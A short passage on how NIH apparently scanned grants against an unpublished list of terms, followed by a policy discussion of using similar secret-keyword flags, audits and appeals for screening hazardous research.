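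NIH did not give its employees the list of terms. In Government Executive's *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’*, from May 2026, a program director says colleagues pieced together their own list, which included "gender", "climate change" and "vaccine acceptance". The director said a grant containing "diverse perspectives" would need a written justification or a synonym, such as "various perspectives". It was unclear, the director added, who made the final decision. The reviews held up some payments, and Government Executive cites a New York Times report that the scans contributed to a slowdown in new awards. NIH replied that it relies on longstanding review processes to ensure grants comply with the law and its priorities. A health department spokesman told NOTUS that research would continue uninterrupted during the review.

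A hazard screener could use the same automatic flags, holds and manual reviews, with a different secret list of terms. Secrecy is easier to justify for hazards, because publishing the terms could help an attacker, but it would also make political additions to the list harder to notice. A funder could publish its criteria and the number of papers it holds up in each field, while independent auditors check the secret terms against those criteria. Authors could then appeal a flag as unrelated to mass harm. Authors could also reword a hazardous passage to avoid a blocklist, just as they can replace "diverse" with "various".
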